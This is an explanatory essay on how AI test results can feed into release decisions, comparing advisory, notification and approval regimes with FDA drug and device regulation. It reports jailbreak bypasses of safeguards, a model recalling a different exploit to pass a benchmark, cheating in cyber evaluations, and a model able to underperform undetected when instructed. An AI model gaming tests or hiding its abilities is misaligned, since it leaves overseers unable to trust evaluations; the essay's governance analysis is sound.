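# Advice, notification or approval: how AI test results can affect the decision to release a model

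## Three ways a test result can affect a release

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the developer releases it to outside users. It matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models, and the British and American governments have set up bodies that test them too.

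Governments can connect a model's test results to its release in three ways. The results may serve only as advice to the developer. The developer may have to notify a regulator, after which it is free to launch, or it may need the regulator's permission. Regulators of medicines, medical devices and chemicals have long used notification and permission, and the debate about AI draws on that experience. In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, asked the US Congress for a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs may be sold in the United States.

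### What a test produces

A test result may be a capability score, a safeguard failure or a risk judgement. A capability score measures what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, reports that Astra scored 48.44% on 156 questions about biology experiments that had gone wrong, or 63.46% after an adjustment for the questions it refused. OpenAI set the warning mark at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs.

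Someone has to choose that mark, and often there is no obvious choice. For a test in which the model predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals, OpenAI provisionally chose 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that the choice was difficult. Astra scored 0.42. A perfect score can also mislead. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspects that this score is inflated, because in one task the model could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

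A safeguard failure occurs when testers show that they can get past a model's protections, which include its trained refusals and its classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Testers usually do this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to extract help that the model should refuse. Capability tests need a different set-up from safeguard tests. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had switched off the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, to measure the model's underlying hacking skill. UK AISI is a government body that tests frontier models but has no power to block them. A successful attack with the classifiers off is evidence of skill, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could get the same help from the released product.

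Even a small failure rate per query can matter, because attackers can try repeatedly. OpenAI reported that Astra resisted malicious instructions hidden in third-party content 99.79% of the time per query, up from 96.23%. If a model resists each attempt with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, it resists all *n* of them with probability *q*ⁿ. For *q* = 0.9979 and *n* = 1,000, that is about 12%, so the attacker has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests also accounts for repeated attempts, counting the model as passing at a budget of *n* attempts only if it resists all of them.

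A regulator learns little from hearing that testers found a bypass, unless they also learn how much skill and time it took. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, so a regulator who refused every model with a known bypass would refuse them all. But for certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40.

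A risk judgement combines such evidence to state how dangerous the model is. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal. After combining benchmarks, its own experts' attempts and outside testing, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold. It still released the model, with stronger safeguards, because its rules require protections at the Critical level but do not automatically bar release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have little guidance on this step, in which they must turn the results of a risk analysis into a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

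Models can also make their own test results unreliable. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on a test, when instructed to, without being detected. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that drug regulators have an easier task, because they know that a new drug may damage the liver and can measure the damage and estimate its probability. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI, let alone their probabilities. Whoever decides on releases will therefore sometimes release a harmful model and sometimes hold back a good one.

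### Advice, notification and approval

In the **advisory model**, test findings go to the developer, who alone decides whether to release. The testers can warn, argue and publish, but they cannot stop the release.

In the **notification model**, the developer must inform a regulator, sometimes wait a fixed time, and may then launch unless stopped. Under British planning law, the builder of certain wind turbines in Scotland notifies the planning authority and may start work after 28 days if the authority has not called for formal approval. This example comes from the UK's answers to ACA-Europe's *The judge and inert administration. Administrative discretionary power* (2023), a questionnaire for administrative courts. Some notification duties have no waiting period. Executive Order 14110, a US order of 2023 that is no longer in force, required developers to report certain test results to the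 government but, as Carpenter and Ezell note, did not link the reports to any approval.

In the **approval model**, release is unlawful until a regulator permits it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this model is powerful because it combines compulsory tests with a veto. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would otherwise gather, so the firm tests more and uses the methods the regulator prescribes. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that a firm that cannot sell without approval has a strong reason to comply, whereas large technology companies can budget for fines. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, still calls for much preparatory work before approval becomes mandatory.

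Five questions separate the models. The table gives the pure forms, and real laws often mix them.

| Question | Advisory model | Notification model | Approval model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer | The developer, unless the regulator intervenes | The regulator |
| Who carries the burden of proof? | Nobody in law; the testers must persuade the developer | The regulator, who must show grounds for stopping the launch | The developer, who must show that the product is safe enough |
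| What is the silence rule? | Release allowed | Release allowed once any waiting period ends | Release still barred |
| How long does the clock run? | No legal clock; the developer picks the date | A fixed waiting period, or none | Until the regulator decides, even if it misses a target date |
| What can the regulator do after release? | Nothing under the testing arrangement itself | Whatever the statute allows; without a waiting period this is the only brake | Usually restrict or withdraw the product, or demand further studies |

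The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for frontier AI. Suppose tests leave it unclear whether a model could help a novice attack a power grid. On the same evidence, the developer can release the model if the regulator has to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe.

Post-release power is a regulator's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a product already on the market. It can partly make up for weak powers before launch, though regulators can find it hard to use. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. For AI, the usefulness of this power depends largely on how the model is released. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published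 the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have a copy and no recall will reach every copy.

### When the regulator does not answer

The silence rule determines whether a developer may legally release a model if the regulator has not acted by its deadline. It settles the outcome whenever the regulator has too few staff, does not know how to test the model, or would prefer not to take responsibility for a decision.

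Administrative law has long dealt with authorities that don't answer applications in time. Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma, in *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law*, distinguish a negative fiction, in which silence counts as a refusal, from a positive one, in which it counts as approval, and observe that no legal system uses only one of them. Under the Polish government's *Silent approval procedure*, certain business applications count as approved if the authority neither decides nor objects by the deadline. Under South Coast AQMD's *Rule 215. Permits Deemed Denied* (1976), which covers equipment that may pollute the air in the Los Angeles area, applicants may treat an overdue permit as denied. This lets them appeal, which they could not do while the application was simply unanswered.

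Potential danger is one natural reason to require explicit approval. According to *Tacit consent*, a guide for applicants from Knowsley Council, an English local authority, silence means approval unless an application could affect public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment. A model being tested for its ability to assist cyberattacks would clearly fall under that exception. The council also treats silence as consent only if the application is complete and includes any required fee. This condition matters for frontier AI because a regulator that can declare an application incomplete can extend a short deadline almost at will.

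The silence rule also helps identify misleading names. A "notification" works as approval if the developer must wait for a positive answer, as with the US premarket notification for medical devices, known as 510(k). A permit that is granted automatically when the deadline passes works as notification whenever the regulator is too busy to object. Advice can also work as approval if the government backs it with a threat. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank opposed to licensing AI, called the voluntary US review of 2026 "a licensing system in disguise". The practical test is whether anything happens to a developer that launches without a positive answer.

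### An invented case: the finding on day 20

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to launch a frontier model on day 30. It gives the model to government testers on day 0 and, where the law requires it, notifies the regulator or applies for permission the same day. On day 20, the testers find that they can bypass the safeguards against cyber misuse and get the model to help with attacks it should refuse.

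Under the advisory model, the testers send the finding to the developer, who may lawfully repair the safeguards, postpone the launch, or release on day 30 with the weakness still there. Under a notification model with a 30-day waiting period, the regulator has ten days left to show grounds for stopping the launch. If it does nothing, the developer may launch on day 30. Without a waiting period, the developer could have launched before the testers found anything, leaving the regulator with only its post-release powers. Under the approval model, the developer may not release the model, even after day 30, until the regulator gives permission. To get permission, the developer has to show that it has closed the bypass or that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "release gate" of this kind, which would let the regulator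 require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of simply approving or refusing the release.

Advice, notification and approval can each lead to the wrong decision. Holding the model back may be wrong if the bypass took a team of specialists several months and gave them little that they could not already do, while releasing it is probably wrong if an amateur could repeat the bypass in an afternoon. The three arrangements determine who has to make that decision with ten days to go, and what happens if they can't.

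### What a state promises when it promises testing

The same finding also matters to other states. Suppose the developer's home state has promised them that it will have its frontier models tested before release. By day 20 the testers have found the weakness, so the state has kept its promise. Under the advisory model the developer can still launch on day 30, even though attackers could then use the model against banks and hospitals in the other states.

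Some comparisons of national policy treat testing and control over release as separate matters. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries on each. A country can reach the top tier for testing with adversarial tests, evaluation of whole systems and assessment before deployment, without having the power to stop a launch. Control over deployment has its own score, but one of its indicators groups approval, licensing and filing requirements together. A state where the developer files a form and a state where it waits for permission could both meet that indicator, although the invented model would be on sale on day 30 only in the first.

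A promise to test therefore means little unless it covers what happens after a bad result. The other states would need to know who can stop the release, on what evidence, and whether it goes ahead if nobody has answered by day 30.

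## Drug approval: no sale without permission

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. From 1938 to 1962, the law instead followed a notification model with a waiting period. Congress began requiring approval after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad.

### The 60-day clock

In 1937 the American company Massengill sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without first testing whether it was poisonous. It killed 107 people. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, the company had broken only a labelling rule, which reserved the word "elixir" for solutions containing alcohol.

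Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, the maker of a new drug had to send the FDA an application with evidence that the drug was safe. The maker could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within a set period, ordinarily 60 days. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives 180 days as the legal maximum. Because applications took effect by default, the Act's marginal note on refusals reads "Order refusing to permit application to become effective" (reproduced in Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018).

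Richardson-Merrell's application to sell thalidomide in the United States reached the FDA in September 1960. The American company had licensed the drug from its German maker, Chemie Grünenthal. Germans could buy it over the counter, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined as one of its few medical officers. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more. The FDA historian John Swann explains in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that a need for more information could reset the 60-day clock, and did so several times. By the FDA's account, the company kept pressing her to approve the drug.

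The application was still pending in late 1961, when Grünenthal took thalidomide off the German market. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States. Richardson-Merrell had already given the drug to some American doctors for trials. The 1938 Act allowed such trials but, according to Swann in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*, gave no detailed rules for overseeing them.

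Accounts differ on what Kelsey had to prove. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she could refuse the application only by proving the drug unsafe. Peltzman writes that the FDA could refuse whenever the maker had not adequately demonstrated safety, which agrees better with the FDA's account of why she withheld approval. In practice she never needed to formally refuse, because she could find the evidence incomplete and restart the review period. But she had to act before each deadline, and a less careful official could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing.

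The Cato Institute (2024) disputes the popular account that the FDA had already rejected thalidomide. The review was still under way, and the FDA might have approved the drug in the end. Kelsey's requests delayed the decision long enough for doctors in other countries to discover the harm the drug caused.

### What Congress changed in 1962

The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the 1938 Act, so the case was not an obvious argument for a new law. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings in 1959 on a different problem, new drugs of doubtful value selling at high prices. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted on that problem without thalidomide. University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* partly credits a July 1962 Washington Post profile of Kelsey with advancing amendments that Congress had been debating for years.

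The U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962* reversed the silence rule, so a drug stays off the market if the government misses its deadline to act. Nobody may sell a new drug across state lines unless an approval is in effect. The government has 180 days from filing, or longer if the applicant agrees, to either approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing. Congress also replaced "effective" with "approved" in the clause on prescriptions. Under the transition clause, applications that had already taken effect counted as approved.

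The burden of proof now lay clearly with the maker. The FDA must refuse a drug if the safety tests are inadequate, if the results don't show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell whether it is safe. It must also refuse if the maker lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug works as the label claims. This evidence has to come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts.

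The Act also gave the government power to withdraw an approval after a drug's release if new evidence undermines the case for the drug. The head of the department can suspend an approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard. Applicants have 60 days to challenge a refusal or withdrawal in a federal appeals court.

### From first trial to decision

A drug today goes through a notification stage before it reaches the approval stage. The company, known as the sponsor, sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for testing the drug on people. If the FDA does not respond within 30 days, the trial may begin. If the FDA thinks the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable risk, or cannot judge the risk from what the sponsor has sent, it can impose a clinical hold, which prevents the trial from starting until the sponsor has dealt with the problem. The FDA can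 also put a hold on a trial already under way.

If the regulator does not respond, a company may start an early trial but may not sell the drug. One justification for the difference is that an early trial involves only a small number of people, who have agreed to take the drug and are monitored by doctors.

Human testing usually has three phases. In phase 1, researchers typically give the drug to 20 to 80 people to find tolerable doses and common side effects. In phase 2, they try it on up to several hundred patients who have the disease. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients, and researchers usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a side effect affects one person in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has about a 26% chance of including at least one case.

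The sponsor then files a new drug application containing the trial results, the manufacturing details and the proposed label. The FDA first takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within 6. For drugs with a new active ingredient, those periods start after the 60-day check, so the full wait is about 12 or 8 months. If the FDA misses its date, the sponsor still has to wait for a decision. No law obliges the FDA to meet the goals, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* pointed out in 2008. After a decade in which the FDA nearly always acted on time, Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* reported that the agency was missing deadlines again.

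After its review, the FDA either approves the drug, sometimes with a requirement for further studies, or sends a complete response letter explaining why it cannot approve the application as it stands. The sponsor can then correct the problems and resubmit. In the first half of 2022, according to Pink Sheet, the FDA approved 19 novel drugs and sent 14 of these letters.

### Advisory committees and aducanumab

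For difficult applications, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside specialists. The committee hears from the company and the FDA's reviewers, usually in public, and votes on the FDA's questions. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. This adds the advisory model to an approval regime, but the advice goes to the regulator rather than to the developer.

The committee vote on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows how little legal weight such votes carry. The company Biogen had stopped two phase 3 trials of the drug early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis of one trial suggested that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no such benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether the favourable trial could count as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was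 uncertain and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets it rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The surrogate was a reduction in amyloid plaques, brain deposits that many researchers link to the disease. Biogen had to run another trial to confirm that patients benefited. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on accelerated approval, and three members resigned in protest. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

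The committee could not stop the approval or authorize the drug's sale, even by a unanimous vote. It mainly put the experts' doubts on the public record before the FDA decided.

### Weighing a wrong release against a wrong refusal

Approving aducanumab risked selling patients a useless drug with side effects. Refusing it risked withholding a treatment from people who had few others. A simple rule can compare the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a product causes serious harm, *L* the cost of that harm, and *B* the benefit if the product is safe. The regulator should refuse when

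*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*,

which is the same as refusing when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose a safe drug would bring 100 units of benefit and a harmful one would cause 900 units of harm. The threshold is then a 10% chance of harm (100 / 1,000). If the chance is 5%, the expected harm is 45 and the expected benefit is 95, so the regulator should approve the drug. If it is 15%, the expected harm is 135 and the expected benefit is 85, so the regulator should refuse.

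Officials may feel more pressure to avoid approving a harmful drug than to avoid delaying a good one. People harmed by an approved drug can testify before Congress, while patients who die for lack of a drug still under review seldom know that it would have saved them, and few people blame the regulator for their deaths. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for civilian service after she kept thalidomide off the market, but it seems unlikely that an official would receive one for approving a good drug a year early.

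Suppose an official expects the full blame for any harm but credit for only a quarter of the benefit. The official's threshold falls to 25 / 925, or about 2.7%. The official now rejects the drug with a 5% chance of harm, although approving it would have produced an expected gain of 50 units. Across many such drugs, the regulator would prevent some disasters, but the benefits lost would exceed the harm avoided.

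A regulator without this bias may still delay approval to get more evidence. Suppose a further trial would show for certain whether the drug with the 5% risk was harmful, and the delay would do patients 10 units of harm. Approving the drug now is worth 50. Waiting, then approving it only if it proves safe, is worth 95 − 10 = 85, so the regulator should wait. Immediate approval would be better only if the delay did more than 45 units of harm.

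### Did the 1962 law keep out good drugs?

If the new law made the FDA too cautious, fewer useful drugs should have reached the market after 1962. To check, Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, some 25 more than companies introduced. He then used sales data to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth, and checked the result against expert ratings of drugs. He concluded that consumers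 had lost far more in good drugs than they had saved on useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports another of his estimates, that the withheld drugs could have prevented a net $300–400 million a year in sickness and death.

The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman attributes that decline to ordinary market conditions, and his equation predicts a recovery that never came, but the equation is based on only 15 yearly observations. Other economists proposed different causes, including the possibility that researchers had already made the easier discoveries.

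A comparison with Britain helps separate these explanations, since a worldwide shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but 48% fewer in 1966–71. This is good evidence that something specific to the United States mattered, and the new law is the obvious candidate. It is weaker evidence that patients were worse off overall, because Peltzman left the law's effect on drug safety to a longer study, and the article's estimate therefore excludes any disasters the law prevented.

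Such studies did not persuade policymakers, and a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes their "exceedingly chilly reception". Its author saw no obvious way to settle whether the FDA was too ready to approve drugs or too ready to reject them. The harm from waiting also varies by product. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent economic analysis, estimates that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

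### Approvals just before a deadline

Congress tried to speed up reviews with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies began paying fees to help fund reviews, and the FDA promised to meet target dates. In 1997, the target for standard reviews fell to 10 months, while the target for priority reviews stayed at 6, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). KFF Health News reported that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

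Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked in 2008 whether the targets had made approvals less safe. They collected the approval times of all new molecular entities (a category close to Peltzman's) that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and looked for changes after the targets began. They then compared how often drugs approved shortly before a deadline and drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn from the market or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. In the original results, 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had one of these problems, compared with 3% of the others.

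The FDA could not reproduce the figures. In Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, objected that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the target date. Carpenter then conceded that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, in which 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% of the other 226.

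Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The correction cut the ratio from nearly 5:1 to 3:1, and with so few cases, reclassifying a few drugs could change it again. The drugs themselves may also partly explain the result, if harder applications take longer and so reach the deadline more often.

In a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that decisions piled up before deadlines, and again linked tight timing to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, disputed their analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. The piling up is the better supported finding, since Throckmorton himself described the same pattern, but whether it harms patients remains in dispute. Anyone drafting an AI law with a review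 deadline should at least expect many decisions to arrive in the last weeks before it.

### Could the same system work for AI?

Some AI developers have themselves called for an approval system. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability, and that models should have to pass specific tests before deployment. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who oppose licensing, called such plans a recipe for technological stagnation, a criticism similar to Peltzman's of drug approval. The AI Now Institute quotes both sides in its study of the FDA. Many of the experts it brought together answered "No, at least not in that exact form" when asked whether the country needed an FDA for AI.

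Daniel Carpenter, who also studied the deadlines, and his co-author Ezell are cautious as well. They think a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, its harms may spread from one system to another, and many firms share in building and deploying a model.

Drug approval works as well as it does partly because the product stays the same. AI Now calls a drug a "fixed object", whereas many AI systems keep changing after release. A regulator could partly solve this by approving one version of a model, identified by its weights and safeguards. But a developer may alter the safeguards or give the model new tools within weeks. In the invented case above, a developer that closes the bypass on day 25 has a different product from the one the testers examined on day 20. An approval law would have to specify which changes require a new application.

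FDA staff and the company also agree in advance on a trial's endpoints, the outcomes that will show whether it has succeeded. Frontier AI had no equivalent in 2026, when OpenAI chose its own warning thresholds for GPT-6 Astra. Most capability scores are surrogate endpoints. For example, a model's success on questions about failed biology experiments stands in for how much it would help someone make a weapon, but nobody can yet reliably infer one from the other. Reviewers could therefore disagree about what a model's score shows, as the FDA and its advisory committee did about amyloid plaques.

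AI tests also provide weaker evidence than drug trials. Phase 3 trials compare what happens to patients who take a drug with what happens to similar patients who do not. AI testers can run controlled studies of how much a model helps people with a task, but they cannot let attackers use it against real hospitals and measure the damage. The potential victims cannot consent, as trial participants do. AI models, unlike drugs, can also cheat on tests or hide their abilities.

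Benefits are no easier to establish. AI Now argues that regulators should judge AI products on whether they work as well as on whether they are safe, but the makers of general-purpose models seldom make claims specific enough to test. The decision rule would therefore lack a reliable figure for *B* as well as for *p* and *L*. For this reason, AI Now thinks that FDA methods suit particular applications better than the underlying models. A regulator could check whether a tool for reading X-rays finds tumours, but it would struggle to define success for a model that people use for tasks as different as schoolwork and hacking.

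Expertise is the condition closest to being met. Britain and the United States already have government testers who examine frontier models. But a licensing agency would need far more staff and the money to pay them. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024. AI Now cites an estimate that industry fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The companies also negotiate with the agency over how it uses the fees, and AI Now regards this arrangement as a source of undue influence. An AI regulator could face another conflict of interest if it had to rent computing power from the companies whose products it was reviewing.

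An American agency would also need a carefully written statute. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so AI Now advises Congress to state any new regulator's powers explicitly.

The notification stage before human trials may be easier to copy than the approval stage. A government could require 30 days' notice before a developer gave a limited group of outsiders access to a new model, and let the regulator impose a hold if it had too little information to judge the risk. The regulator would need a fixed version of the model and competent reviewers, both of which are feasible in 2026, but would not need an agreed measure of the model's benefits. It would face the same pressure as Kelsey did, because the developer could go ahead if nobody objected in time.

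## Premarket notification for medical devices and new chemicals

In 1976 Congress passed two laws, one on medical devices and one on chemicals, that required companies to give the government 90 days' notice before selling certain new products. Under both, a company now has to wait for a positive answer. Chemicals are the more useful case for studying the silence rule, which let a company proceed if the agency didn't respond in time, because Congress reversed that rule in 2016 and left the same agency in charge.

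### How the FDA clears a device

Until 1976, the FDA could review a device before sale only by treating it as a drug. Reports of at least 16 deaths among users of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, helped persuade Congress to change that. The new law divided devices into three classes by risk. A tongue depressor is in Class I, a powered wheelchair in Class II and an implantable pacemaker in Class III.

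Congress intended Class III devices to need FDA approval. Makers of other devices only had to notify the agency under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review that the FDA requested, Congress expected the agency to deal with most dangerous devices after they reached the market and did not mean the notice to be a major check before sale.

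A company that uses the route first chooses a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. At least 90 days before it plans to start selling the new device, it sends the FDA a comparison of the two. The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that the new device must be "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. It must have the same intended use. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it passes. If the technology differs, the new device can still pass, provided the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the company's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Those data may come from laboratory tests rather than patients.

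Two physically identical products can have different intended uses. Philip Phillips, a former FDA official, gave the example of a catheter in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010). It is in Class II if sold to map the heart for diagnosis, but in Class III, which requires full approval, if sold for treatment. The FDA has read the rule on changes in technology more loosely. Almost any change raises some new question, so the agency asks whether it raises a new *type* of question. When manufacturers began adding wireless connections to their devices, the FDA set requirements for performance tests and labels instead of reassessing every device.

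If the FDA finds the devices equivalent, it sends the company an order that "clears" the new one for sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days and usually does, but the count stops while it waits for the company to answer its questions. Even after 90 days, the company may not sell the device without the order. Although the route is called a notification, it therefore works as a lighter form of approval. The company carries the burden of proof, as a drug maker does, but has to prove much less.

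The Institute of Medicine found that between 1976 and 2009 the FDA judged only 1–4% of each year's notices not equivalent. About 15% of the Class II and III devices the FDA ruled on in 2005–2007 had new technological characteristics, and it cleared 99.5% of those. Rejections may be rare partly because companies with no plausible predicate have little reason to file.

### Devices without a predicate

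AdvaMed (2021), the device makers' trade association, advises companies that 510(k) is the wrong route if a device's technology raises new questions of safety or effectiveness. Such a device needs either premarket approval or a De Novo request.

Premarket approval is the full review that Congress designed for Class III devices. The company has to provide reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, which normally takes a clinical trial. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, counted an average of 31 new approvals a year from 2008 to 2017, compared with 2,825 clearances. The evidence for approval can still be weaker than what drug makers must supply. The paper cites earlier research in which only 27% of the studies supporting approved heart and blood-vessel devices randomly assigned patients to treatments.

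The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The company must show that general rules, such as those on manufacturing, can keep the device reasonably safe and effective, either alone or with special rules, such as a required performance test. If the FDA agrees, it puts the device in Class I or II, and later devices can use it as a predicate. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) describes De Novo as slower, costlier and more cumbersome than 510(k). Companies therefore have good reason to look for a predicate even when their product is fairly new.

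The FDA had its own reason to accept such claims. If it found that a device was not equivalent, the device would need full approval or reclassification, and the agency lacked the staff for either. Phillips recalled pressure inside the FDA to stretch the idea of equivalence so that products could reach the market quickly.

### The 95 ancestors of a hip implant

At first, a company had to compare its device with one that had been on the market before the 1976 law. The FDA soon allowed chains, in which device A was equivalent to B, B to C, and so on back to a device from before the law. In 1990 Congress accepted this practice and let companies use any legally marketed device as the predicate, as long as it had not come through premarket approval. Nobody has to compare the latest device with the oldest one, so many small differences can add up to a large one. *Identification of predicate creep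 under the 510(k) process* describes how the FDA has cleared heavily altered and even novel devices in this way.

The first device in the chain may not have been safe either. The 1976 law required the FDA to sort existing types of device into classes, which took until 1988, but neither the agency nor its advisers assessed the safety of each product. Clearance therefore means that a device is about as safe as its predicate, which may never have had a safety review.

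The DePuy ASR XL, a hip replacement in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup, illustrates both problems. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, but the law let some Class III devices use 510(k) until the FDA wrote rules requiring approval for them. At the end of 2012, the FDA had still not written those rules for 19 types of device. It cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) traces the implant back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades, including 52 versions of the cup or its parts.

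In September 2008, two months after that clearance, Australia's national joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing an unusually high number of ASR hips. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, giving declining demand as one reason. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate of repeat surgery within five years at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

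A related DePuy product, the ASR resurfacing implant, went through the stricter premarket approval route. It caps the patient's own hip bone instead of replacing the joint. According to The BMJ, the FDA treated resurfacing as a new technique and asked DePuy for a clinical study. The implant went on sale in Europe but never won approval in the United States, so it stayed off the American market, while another ASR implant entered through 510(k).

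A trial might not have exposed the fault quickly. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes the three authors as arguing only that a trial "might have identified" the high failure rate, which was visible in the Australian registry's data after nine months. Suppose researchers had given the ASR to 200 patients and other hips to another 200. At the British rates, about 26 people in the first group and 6 in the second would have needed repeat surgery within five years. At nine months the difference would have been much smaller, and easier to detect in a national registry, which covers far more patients.

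Surgical meshes are another example. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. The FDA's public files contained no clinical data for any of them, and the files for six lacked the summary that the law requires. Unpublished data may exist, but an outside doctor could not check them.

### Do cleared devices cause more harm?

The best-known criticism of 510(k) comes from Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011). They checked how each device had reached the market in the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 where the FDA believed the device could cause serious illness or death. Eighty (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Another eight were exempt from review. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of device studies, notes that 13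 of the 80 were Class III devices, which Congress had meant to go through premarket approval.

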